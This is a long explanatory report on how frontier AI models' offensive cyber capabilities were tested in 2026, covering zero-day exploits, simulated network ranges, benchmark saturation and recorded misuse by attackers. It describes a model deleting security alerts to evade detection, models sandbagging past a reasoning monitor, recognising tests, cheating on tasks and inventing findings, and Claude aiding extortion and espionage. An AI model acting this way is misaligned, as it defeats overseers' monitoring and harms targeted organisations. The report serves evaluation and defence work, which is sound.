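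The zero-days Astra found along the way varied widely in severity. One flaw in a widely deployed open-source database let an attacker with network access run commands on the server, and it affected several release lines, including the latest. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them. A third let the model run code through a common browser's JavaScript engine. The browser's content sandbox was off for that test, so an attack on an ordinary installation would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

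Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI concluded that the same model could independently find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, and rated it Critical.

The two statements can both be true. Irregular's statement describes its own tests, and OpenAI had different results to draw on, including its success against the official release of a browser. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened", since a browser's normal protections aren't the strictest available.

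The model may also have had fewer resources in Irregular's tests. OpenAI let Astra use the web and work for more than a day with dozens of subagents. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, so the model couldn't look up documentation or earlier research on its target. Longer runs usually improve results, so with a larger budget the model might have passed some of the Irregular tests it failed.

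The failure on the Elite challenges makes a high success rate against the hardest targets unlikely, but it does not rule out occasional successes, which may be enough for a determined attacker. A model with a 35% chance of solving each of seven such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

OpenAI has good evidence for its claim that Astra can build a working attack on a hardened target without step-by-step guidance. FrontierCyber also supports the requirement that the exploits cover all severity levels, because the effects of the flaws ranged from altered text messages to control of a database server. The word "many" still has the weakest support. OpenAI reported two complete attacks on hardened products, and Irregular tested a much broader set of targets, but none of those were fully hardened.

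Later results support the generous reading better. On December 1, AISI reported that in every completed run, Astra had broken into a simulated network that had stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6 Cyber produced 588 exploits for unknown Linux flaws, which gives OpenAI far more cases than it had in September, though all of them target one kernel and require the attacker to already have access to the machine.

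## Attacks on whole networks

An exploit usually gets an attacker onto one machine, while the data they want is on another. Moving between the two differs from breaking a program because nobody has told the attacker where the weakness is. OpenAI built a test scenario called Binary Exploitation around this difference. In a CTF, the model gets a program and an instruction to reverse-engineer it. In this scenario, the model had to notice for itself that a server on the internal network was running a modified program, find a copy of that program elsewhere, work out its flaw and exploit it on the server.

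A model attacking a network also has to keep track of what it has learned. A password found on one server may become useful on another twenty steps later, long after the file that contained it has left the model's context window. And it has to recover from mistakes that produce no error message, such as spending hours on a machine that holds nothing of value.

These abilities can improve without any change in CTF scores. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional CTFs but passed 80% of OpenAI's network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

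### How errors add up

A small improvement in a model's reliability on single steps can greatly increase how often it completes an attack on a whole network. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. If failures are independent and the model cannot retry a failed step, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete 0.95³² ≈ 19% of its runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete 72%. That four-point difference in reliability would barely show on a test of single steps.

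Real chains are easier to complete, because a model that fails a step can often try again. Allowing one retry at each step raises the success rate per step from 95% to 99.75%, and the completion rate from 19% to 92%. There may also be several routes to the goal. If two separate routes each have a 19% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 35%. In OpenAI's HTTPS Oracle scenario, for example, the intended route to a password was to break faulty encryption. GPT-5.3-Codex instead read the password from system logs crossing the network. When OpenAI closed that route, the model found the intended one.

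Retries don't help a model that lacks the skill for one step, however reliable it is on the other 31.

### OpenAI's ranges

OpenAI introduced its cyber range in April 2025 with o3, which couldn't get through the simulated networks without solution code. Later models sometimes needed hints too. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, models completed the Binary Exploitation scenario only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses the exploit required.

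By February 2026 the range had 15 scenarios. In an easy one, the model finds a failed print job that contains sensitive information and uses that information to reach another machine. In a harder one, the model has to control its target through an intermediate machine over unreliable connections, testing which connections work and waiting for responses. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

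| Model | Scenarios passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 of 15 | 73% |

All five models passed the same seven scenarios, so their scores differ only because of the other eight. The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is also too low, because it counts four scenarios as failures even though OpenAI shows no result for them. The model passed 7 of the 11 scenarios with a result, or 64%.

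A model passes a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 4.2% chance of success on each attempt has an even chance of passing. This makes small differences between models' scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 passed one fewer scenario than GPT-5.3-Codex because it failed Firewall Evasion, in which the model has to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex had found that flaw by probing the service, without web access. The newer model may have been slightly worse at this kind of work or just unlucky.

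The rise from 53% to 80% is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that the older model had failed, and failed one that the older model had passed, Leaked Token. OpenAI had found an unintended weakness in that scenario during the GPT-5.2-Codex release and fixed it, so the older model may have relied on the weakness to pass.

### Anthropic's tests with and without a toolkit

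In 2025, Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a test of how much a model's tools affect such results. They ran six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network reproduced the breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, and another was based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier.

Without special tools, no model completed an attack on any of the ten networks. The best result was Claude Sonnet 3.5 stealing a single file from one network. The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that converts a model's chosen next step into the exact commands for carrying it out. With Incalmo, models took over five networks completely and four partly. The prompts only introduced the toolkit, the scenario and the goal.

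So the models could already choose a sensible order of attack, but they failed because they couldn't reliably carry it out. A developer who had tested them without the toolkit would have reported almost no ability to attack networks, underestimating what a competent programmer could get from the same models.

*Incalmo* (2025), the paper on the toolkit, extends the test to 40 networks. Incalmo reached the critical assets in 37 of them. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The toolkit mattered more than model size, and even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most networks.

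These results are limited evidence about real attacks. The models used only known vulnerabilities, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these networks in mind, so an attacker would have to add new tools for a real target. The ten networks in Anthropic's account also had no active defences.

By January 2026, models no longer always needed a special toolkit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes an Anthropic update from that month, which reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with standard open-source tools. Models did much better with Incalmo, but anyone can download the standard tools.

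### The Last Ones

Developers also cite ranges that outsiders built. AISI first adapted public CTFs, then moved to its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the CTFs were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring a defender would have in place.

In The Last Ones, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the task's 32 steps fall into nine milestones and include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering a program. Runs could use up to 100 million tokens.

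In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The results for Opus 4.6 are weak evidence that the model gets stuck at particular obstacles rather than failing at random. If every step had been equally hard and any failure had ended the run, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95% reliability per step. The model would then have finished roughly one run in five, and the chance of it finishing none of its ten runs, as happened, would have been only about 9%.

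Mythos Preview also got stuck and couldn't complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range focused on industrial control systems. It stalled in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, which left its skill with industrial equipment largely untested. AISI therefore doesn't take the result as proof that the model is bad at attacking industrial control systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from dig.watch, reports that AISI therefore believes the recent gains were not limited to a single model family.

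### Zero Energy

AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, so a solution was guaranteed to exist, as in a CTF. The Zero Energy range has no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a network whose design had passed a security review.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as that of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The corporate, management and research parts each have their own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. AISI built the range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's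 National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

The model started on an attack machine that was connected to the network, but it had no login details. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain and gave it no other guidance. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an intruder can often use it in place of the password.

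| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that many headlines used although it is far from typical. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove near-perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about 5% of the time. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is clear, although AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

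AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, notes that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Some coverage compared those five months with the five hours the model took to complete it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and that nobody has published how long human attackers would need.

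How the models got into the network matters more to the conclusion about their cyber capability than how quickly they did it. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses about how its services behaved and designing experiments to test them. They also combined findings from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier cyber ranges.

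The result is relevant to the strategy condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target. OpenAI's browser and kernel exploits from September provided little evidence that this condition was met. AISI considers its results support for the Critical rating, and they fit the definition's wording. They became public in December, after OpenAI had reached its verdict.

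Zero Energy is less clearly a hardened target. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. And the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

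These faults do little to weaken the comparison between the three models, since all three attacked the same network, but they make the success rates less informative about how the models would perform against a well-run company. In effect, the models started with access that a real intruder would have had to gain. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting inside it.

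The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network is easier to navigate but offers fewer ways in. A real company has employees who open deceptive emails and forgotten old servers. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### CyScenarioBench and the evasion scores

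Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks. The model has to run a multi-stage operation under constraints, choose well when the plan branches, and recover when the network isn't in the expected state. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of these scenarios in the same month that it passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range. A model's score on a cyber range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what that range tests.

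Irregular measures evasion separately, on its short challenges. The table sets the two results side by side.

| Model | CyScenarioBench, average success | Solved at least once | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | None | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 5 of 11 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Not reported | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 | 52% |

The number of scenarios changed between GPT-5.4 and Astra, so the early rows aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. In the last two rows, which Irregular published together, the average success rate more than doubled while the evasion score changed by one point. Astra also scored 100% on the firm's short challenges in network attacks and in exploitation, where Sol had scored 94% and 85%.

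The flat evasion score is the best public evidence on this point, and it suggests that models became much better at attacking networks without becoming better at hiding. However, the test may have missed some improvement, because the score depends partly on two challenges that may be unusually hard. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once and had a perfect record in the other two categories, so both of the challenges it never solved must have been about evasion.

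### The missing defender

No range that developers have cited includes people who notice an intruder and respond. AISI acknowledged that The Last Ones didn't penalize models for setting off security alerts. OpenAI gives the same reason for not treating its scenarios as hardened targets, and adds that they contain less of the clutter that builds up on a network in use. Zero Energy came closer because its machines had automated protection, which the Astra models got past in every completed run. But nobody was reading the alerts, so the result doesn't show whether the models avoided detection or were detected without anyone responding.

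Detection makes long attacks harder for models that fail often, because each retry is another chance to be noticed. In a hypothetical case where every action carries a 1% risk that a defender spots the attacker and shuts them out, a model that succeeds on 95% of its tries would finish a 32-step attack about 71% of the time. A model that succeeds on 20% of its tries would need about 160 actions and finish about 21% of the time. On a range with no defender and no limit on attempts, both models would finish every run and receive the same score.

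One of OpenAI's scenarios, EDR Evasion, did temporarily lock out a model that triggered too many defences at once. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour. No model in OpenAI's published results passed the scenario. In its early attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered so many alerts that it was blocked from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that collected the alerts, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag.

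OpenAI fixed the leak, and the model kept trying similar tricks without success. Deleting alerts was resourceful, and real intruders do it too, but it works only if nobody has read the alerts yet.

How much the missing defender matters depends on the target, because some real organisations have security staff who fail to notice an attack. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Against the other organisation, a model whose activity was easy to detect might have done as well as a stealthy one.

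## When the tests stop separating models

By the time AISI published its Zero Energy results in December 2026, the range no longer separated the two strongest models by success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached the goal in every completed run. Only GPT-5.6 Sol failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes it as the control model.

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100%, because, as Epoch AI points out, faulty questions can make the last points impossible to earn or a matter of luck. The same improvement also raises a score less near the top. Tripling a model's odds of solving a task raises its score from 50% to 75%, but from 95% to only about 98%. On a 40-task test such as Cybench, the first gain is ten tasks and the second is about one.

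### What a test can rule out

Developers used many of their cyber tests to show that a model lacked a dangerous capability. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its challenges on exploiting insecure server software as "effective rule-out evaluations". It reasoned that a model without these skills probably couldn't run an attack by itself or give experts much help. The argument goes like this:

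1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass this test.
2. This model failed the test, although it tried its best and had good tools.
3. So this model doesn't have the dangerous capability.

If the model passes, premise 2 is false and the argument supports no conclusion. To conclude that the model has reached the threshold, a developer must assume instead that any model that passes the test has the dangerous capability. That assumption is clearly false for a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, because CTFs leave out most of an attack.

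A test provides less evidence as it saturates. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being Critical, and a Critical model would pass the test 99% of the time. If only 10% of weaker models pass, a failure lowers the probability to below 1%, and a pass raises it to about 81%. If 95% of weaker models pass, a pass raises it only to about 31%. A pass is therefore informative only if weaker models usually fail, which is why it helps that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy.

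In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that it could rule out Critical capability. As evidence, it cited Sol's results on VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI extended the conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they were weaker than Sol on tests such as its CTF set. A month later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

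Premise 1 is the weaker one, since a Critical model might also have failed VulnLMP if OpenAI had given it poor tools. But later results support the July verdict. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Sol broke only one of the 22 targets, while Astra broke ten.

### The tests that developers dropped

| Test | Developer | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Anthropic | Declared saturated in February; gone from the September card |
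| CyberGym | Anthropic | Preferred to CTFs in April; retired as saturated by September |
| CTF set | OpenAI | Sol scored 96.7% in July; retired as saturated in September |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | Retired as saturated in September |
| VulnLMP | OpenAI | Replaced in September |

Opus 4.6 solved Cybench tasks on 93% of single attempts, and Anthropic expected other cyber benchmarks to become saturated too. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an online critique, Anthropic also wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That was slightly premature, because Opus 4.6 still failed two of seven server-exploitation challenges and about a third of CyberGym's tasks, and CyberGym later distinguished it from Claude Mythos Preview.

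In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models and that it now cared more about real-world tasks than fixed benchmarks. It also corrected older Cybench scores after finding that some successful answers had been marked wrong, which had made earlier models look further from a perfect score than they were.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers only four cyber suites. One is the Firefox 147 test, which was new in April. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%), compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Opus 5. The card has no result for the harder version of the test, which leaves out the two bugs that models exploited most. That version would probably separate the models better.

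OpenAI kept its CTF set useful for longer by replacing the challenges. The version it used in July had 63 challenges, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, rarely solved them. Choosing challenges this way exaggerates progress. Some of the older model's failures were probably bad luck, so even the same model would tend to score higher on a second run.

OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications without seeing their source code. A lack of consistency had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December 2025. OpenAI had already removed its own cyber range from its list of tests for High by July.

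The loss of VulnLMP matters more for the Critical verdict. OpenAI called the CTF set and CVE-Bench saturated but said only that it had retired VulnLMP in favour of other benchmarks and expert-led trials. It published no VulnLMP result for Astra, so outsiders can't compare Astra with Sol on the test that had kept Sol below Critical. The expert-led trials were stricter in one respect, because the experts weren't allowed to steer Astra's research, whereas OpenAI describes Sol's VulnLMP campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time".

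In July, OpenAI reported ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro for information only, with no thresholds. In September it adopted them to assess Astra, but still didn't publish a score that would count as Critical. The biology section of the same system card, by contrast, has a threshold for every test in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again lists the evaluations that inform the Critical assessment separately from the informational ones.

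### Faults in the replacements

Astra may have seen ExploitBench's old flaws during training, a problem known as contamination. The fresh version that OpenAI built to avoid this uses 20 newer, high-severity flaws, and noze gives Sol's results on both versions alongside Astra's:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| Flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |

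The fresh version separates the models much better. Astra's score is 3.4 times Sol's, compared with 1.3 times on the original.

Memory probably doesn't explain all of Astra's 61-point drop. Sol's score fell by 67 points, so either both models had memorised a great deal or the new version is also harder or more strictly scored. Testing old and new flaws of similar difficulty under one scoring rule would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published such a test. Twenty flaws is also a small sample, and repeated attempts at the same flaw add less information than new flaws would. The new version will also become less reliable over time, because later models' training data may include the fixes.

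A stricter scoring rule might keep the original test useful for longer. Astra scored 100% under a rule that gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. Anthropic also counts individual runs, and Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 222 of 410 (54%), which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The public grader for SEC-bench Pro had a different fault, which was that it often misjudged which flaw had caused a crash. This capped the scores, which can look like saturation because scores stop rising even if models keep improving. OpenAI used that grader for GPT-5.6 in July, then added a second AI agent to check root causes before it published Astra's results. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%, according to noze, a difference of about 12 flaws out of 183. The gap is small for two models that differ so much in writing exploits, and the benchmark may be close to its real ceiling.

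In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code and suggested that Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test might come closest. That test gives a model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. In September, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found a flaw in 79–80% of trials, a spread small enough to be chance. They differed more in exploiting the flaws. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. OSS-Fuzz may therefore be saturated for finding flaws but very far from saturated for exploiting them.

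ExploitGym still has room for higher scores, but those scores depend on an AI judge that decides whether an exploit used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested is also the judge, so a comparison of two Claude models' scores also reflects any difference in how they judge. Checks against expert-reviewed runs support the judging method in general, but they don't show that every model applies it equally well.

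### Why GPT-5.5 looked level with Mythos Preview

After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics argued that the company had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie.

Many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to saturated, so even a large difference in skill would have changed the scores very little. In addition, some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before the model was finished. That checkpoint really was about as good as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April.

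Results on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, show why the version matters. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete the range, but the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Luck may explain part of the difference, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the early failure that the released model could not complete the range.

The April version scored higher on tests where scores were further from the maximum. Its lead on ExploitGym (157 tasks to 120) was larger than chance would usually produce. The size of the lead is less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals overlap, putting GPT-5.5 between 1 and 5 months ahead of the earlier trend and Mythos Preview between 3 and 13.

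### What the verdicts rest on now

With fewer useful benchmarks, developers rely more on expert-led trials, outside testers and measures of cost. All three have drawbacks.

| Evidence | Repeatability | Sample size | Openness to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-led trials on real software | Poor, because maintainers fix the flaws | Two reported successes for Astra | OpenAI withholds product names and exploit details |
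| Outside testers | Fair within one round of testing, poor between rounds | From about ten attempts on a range to 226 challenges | Independent of the developer, but many tasks are private |
| Token cost per success | Good if the setup and prices stay the same | No larger than the test behind it | Easy to recalculate if testers publish token counts |

Unlike a rule-out test, an expert-led trial is most informative when the model succeeds. Breaking the official release of a browser is close to what OpenAI's definition of Critical describes, so a success is strong evidence that a model has reached that level. A failure would be much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model might have succeeded with another target or more time.

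Experts can also catch mistakes that an automated grader would miss, such as the missing protections in Astra's first browser test. But OpenAI ran the trial, decided what counted as hardened, and wanted to release the model. It mentions "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and a kernel, but doesn't say how many targets there were or whether Astra failed on any. Two successes on two targets would support a claim about "many" systems far better than two successes on twenty. The maintainers who received OpenAI's reports can check whether the flaws are real, but not whether Astra failed on other targets.

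Expert judgement is less reliable when it supports a finding of lower capability. Anthropic's compliance framework, which covers its legal duties, has two cyber tiers. A Tier 2 model can run attacks entirely by itself and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, partly because "We have yet to see novel offensive capability", though it judged the model close enough to Tier 2 to add safeguards. None of the four test suites in the model's card covers a complete attack on a network, so the decision to rule out Tier 2 relies heavily on what staff had not observed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked.

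Outside testers have less reason to want a favourable result, but they often work under tight limits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week to test Opus 4.6. It had the model attempt hundreds of challenges alone and help cyber experts with real tasks, and found several new vulnerabilities.

The same model's score can also change between rounds. In OpenAI's July card, Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%). In September, it solved 34 of 226 (15%). Irregular had changed which challenges it ran, and other parts of the setup may have changed too. Scores are safe to compare only within the same round, such as Sol's 15% and Astra's 38% in September.

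Testers can also disagree. Irregular judged Sol to be as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. AISI found a clearer improvement, with Sol completing The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

Cost can separate models that both succeed every time. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's. When models sometimes fail, a fair measure has to include the cost of failed attempts. A model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $100 per success, while one that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $40. Lower costs let attackers do more with the same budget, but they don't determine whether a model is Critical, because OpenAI's definition sets no limit on cost.

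### Models that recognise a test

A rule-out argument assumes that the model tried its best. If a model realises it is being tested and holds back, its failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. When AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 3.2% of ordinary runs and in 9% of runs that began with sabotage already under way. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often do this.

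Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and a model can recognise a test without doing it. OpenAI checked whether Astra could sandbag undetected. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, Astra and Sol both dropped from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to do badly. When OpenAI also told them to evade detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a coding test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

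Astra did this when instructed to, and it didn't hide its reasoning when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. There is also evidence of models making the opposite error. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on software tasks, so METR didn't consider its estimate of the model's abilities robust.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is a bigger problem for ratings that place a model below a threshold than for Astra's Critical rating. Astra could not have faked a working browser exploit, and if it held back, it is even more capable than OpenAI reported. Sandbagging is a greater concern for Mythos 5.1's Tier 1 rating. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use, but it also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the company's models most able to control what appears in their written reasoning.

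## Recorded misuse and incidents as evidence

Evidence from real attacks lacks several of the problems that tests have. Nobody prepares the target for a model to solve, and the defences are whatever the victim had. Developers learn about such attacks mainly by monitoring their own platforms, and they publish some of their findings in threat intelligence reports.

Early reports described little gain for attackers. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models for tasks such as translation, debugging code and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave them only limited help beyond what they could get from tools without AI, much as the GPT-4 system card had predicted a year earlier. Google reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in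 January 2025, and in October 2025 OpenAI still said attackers were adding AI to old methods to save time. In November 2025, Google reported malware that queried a language model while it ran, though some of it was experimental.

### Anthropic's two cases of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to release it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, and used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

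The second case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and their software split the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

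Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

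The 80–90% figure describes the share of steps Claude carried out, not how much it added to the group's abilities. Ordinary hacking software has long carried out most of these steps. If a person spends one minute starting a password-guessing program that then runs for ten hours, the program does 99.8% of the work by time. Measuring the uplift from Claude would require knowing how many of the same targets the group could have broken into with its usual staff and tools. Anthropic calls the group well resourced, so it might have broken into all of them, only more slowly.

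### Objections to the espionage report

Security researchers raised two main objections. The first was that outsiders couldn't check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same intruder. Toby Murray pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

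This objection is strong. Anthropic told the authorities and the affected organisations what it knew, but nobody else could verify the number of intrusions, the attribution to China or the 80–90% estimate. SC Media noted in the company's defence that verification often takes time, because victims and government agencies must finish their own investigations before they speak.

The second objection was that the attack wasn't new. Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf, and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic had already partly conceded the point, writing in its report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, found that the group's 30 techniques were comparable to those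 of dozens of medium-risk attackers. According to the study, the new part was how the group had used an AI agent to chain the steps together.

The two sides mostly agree about the techniques and disagree about how much the automation matters. Because the techniques are familiar, defenders' existing detection tools should still work. But a group that can run many intrusions at once with little staff time is more dangerous, even if each intrusion is ordinary. The claimed autonomy also became more plausible by January 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer needed a special toolkit to attack some simulated networks.

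Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), did more to address the first objection by including indicators of compromise for several cases. Microsoft had also described in July how one of the groups stole data and delivered malware, which gives that case some outside support. Neither the indicators nor Microsoft's description helps anyone check the 2025 campaign.

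### The cases of 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists some of them alongside the two cases from 2025.

| Attacker | Targets | Reported successes | What the model did | Failures and human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortionist, 2025 | At least 17 organisations possibly affected | Data stolen from several, including a defence contractor | Helped with intrusions, chose data, wrote ransom notes | Some early attempts to disguise malware failed |
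| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | 80–90% of tactical work | Overstated and invented findings |
| Suspected Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail taken from at least 8 | Automated much of the operation, including rebuilding malware | People directed intrusions and refined the workflows |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 | 3 described | Searched for zero-days and ran reconnaissance | People took part in the intrusions |
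| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 | Helped write an exploit, ran reconnaissance, reviewed code | One person ran the campaign |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Keys stolen from one AI vendor | Tested web applications and tried to exploit them | Never reached the unreleased Claude model it was after |

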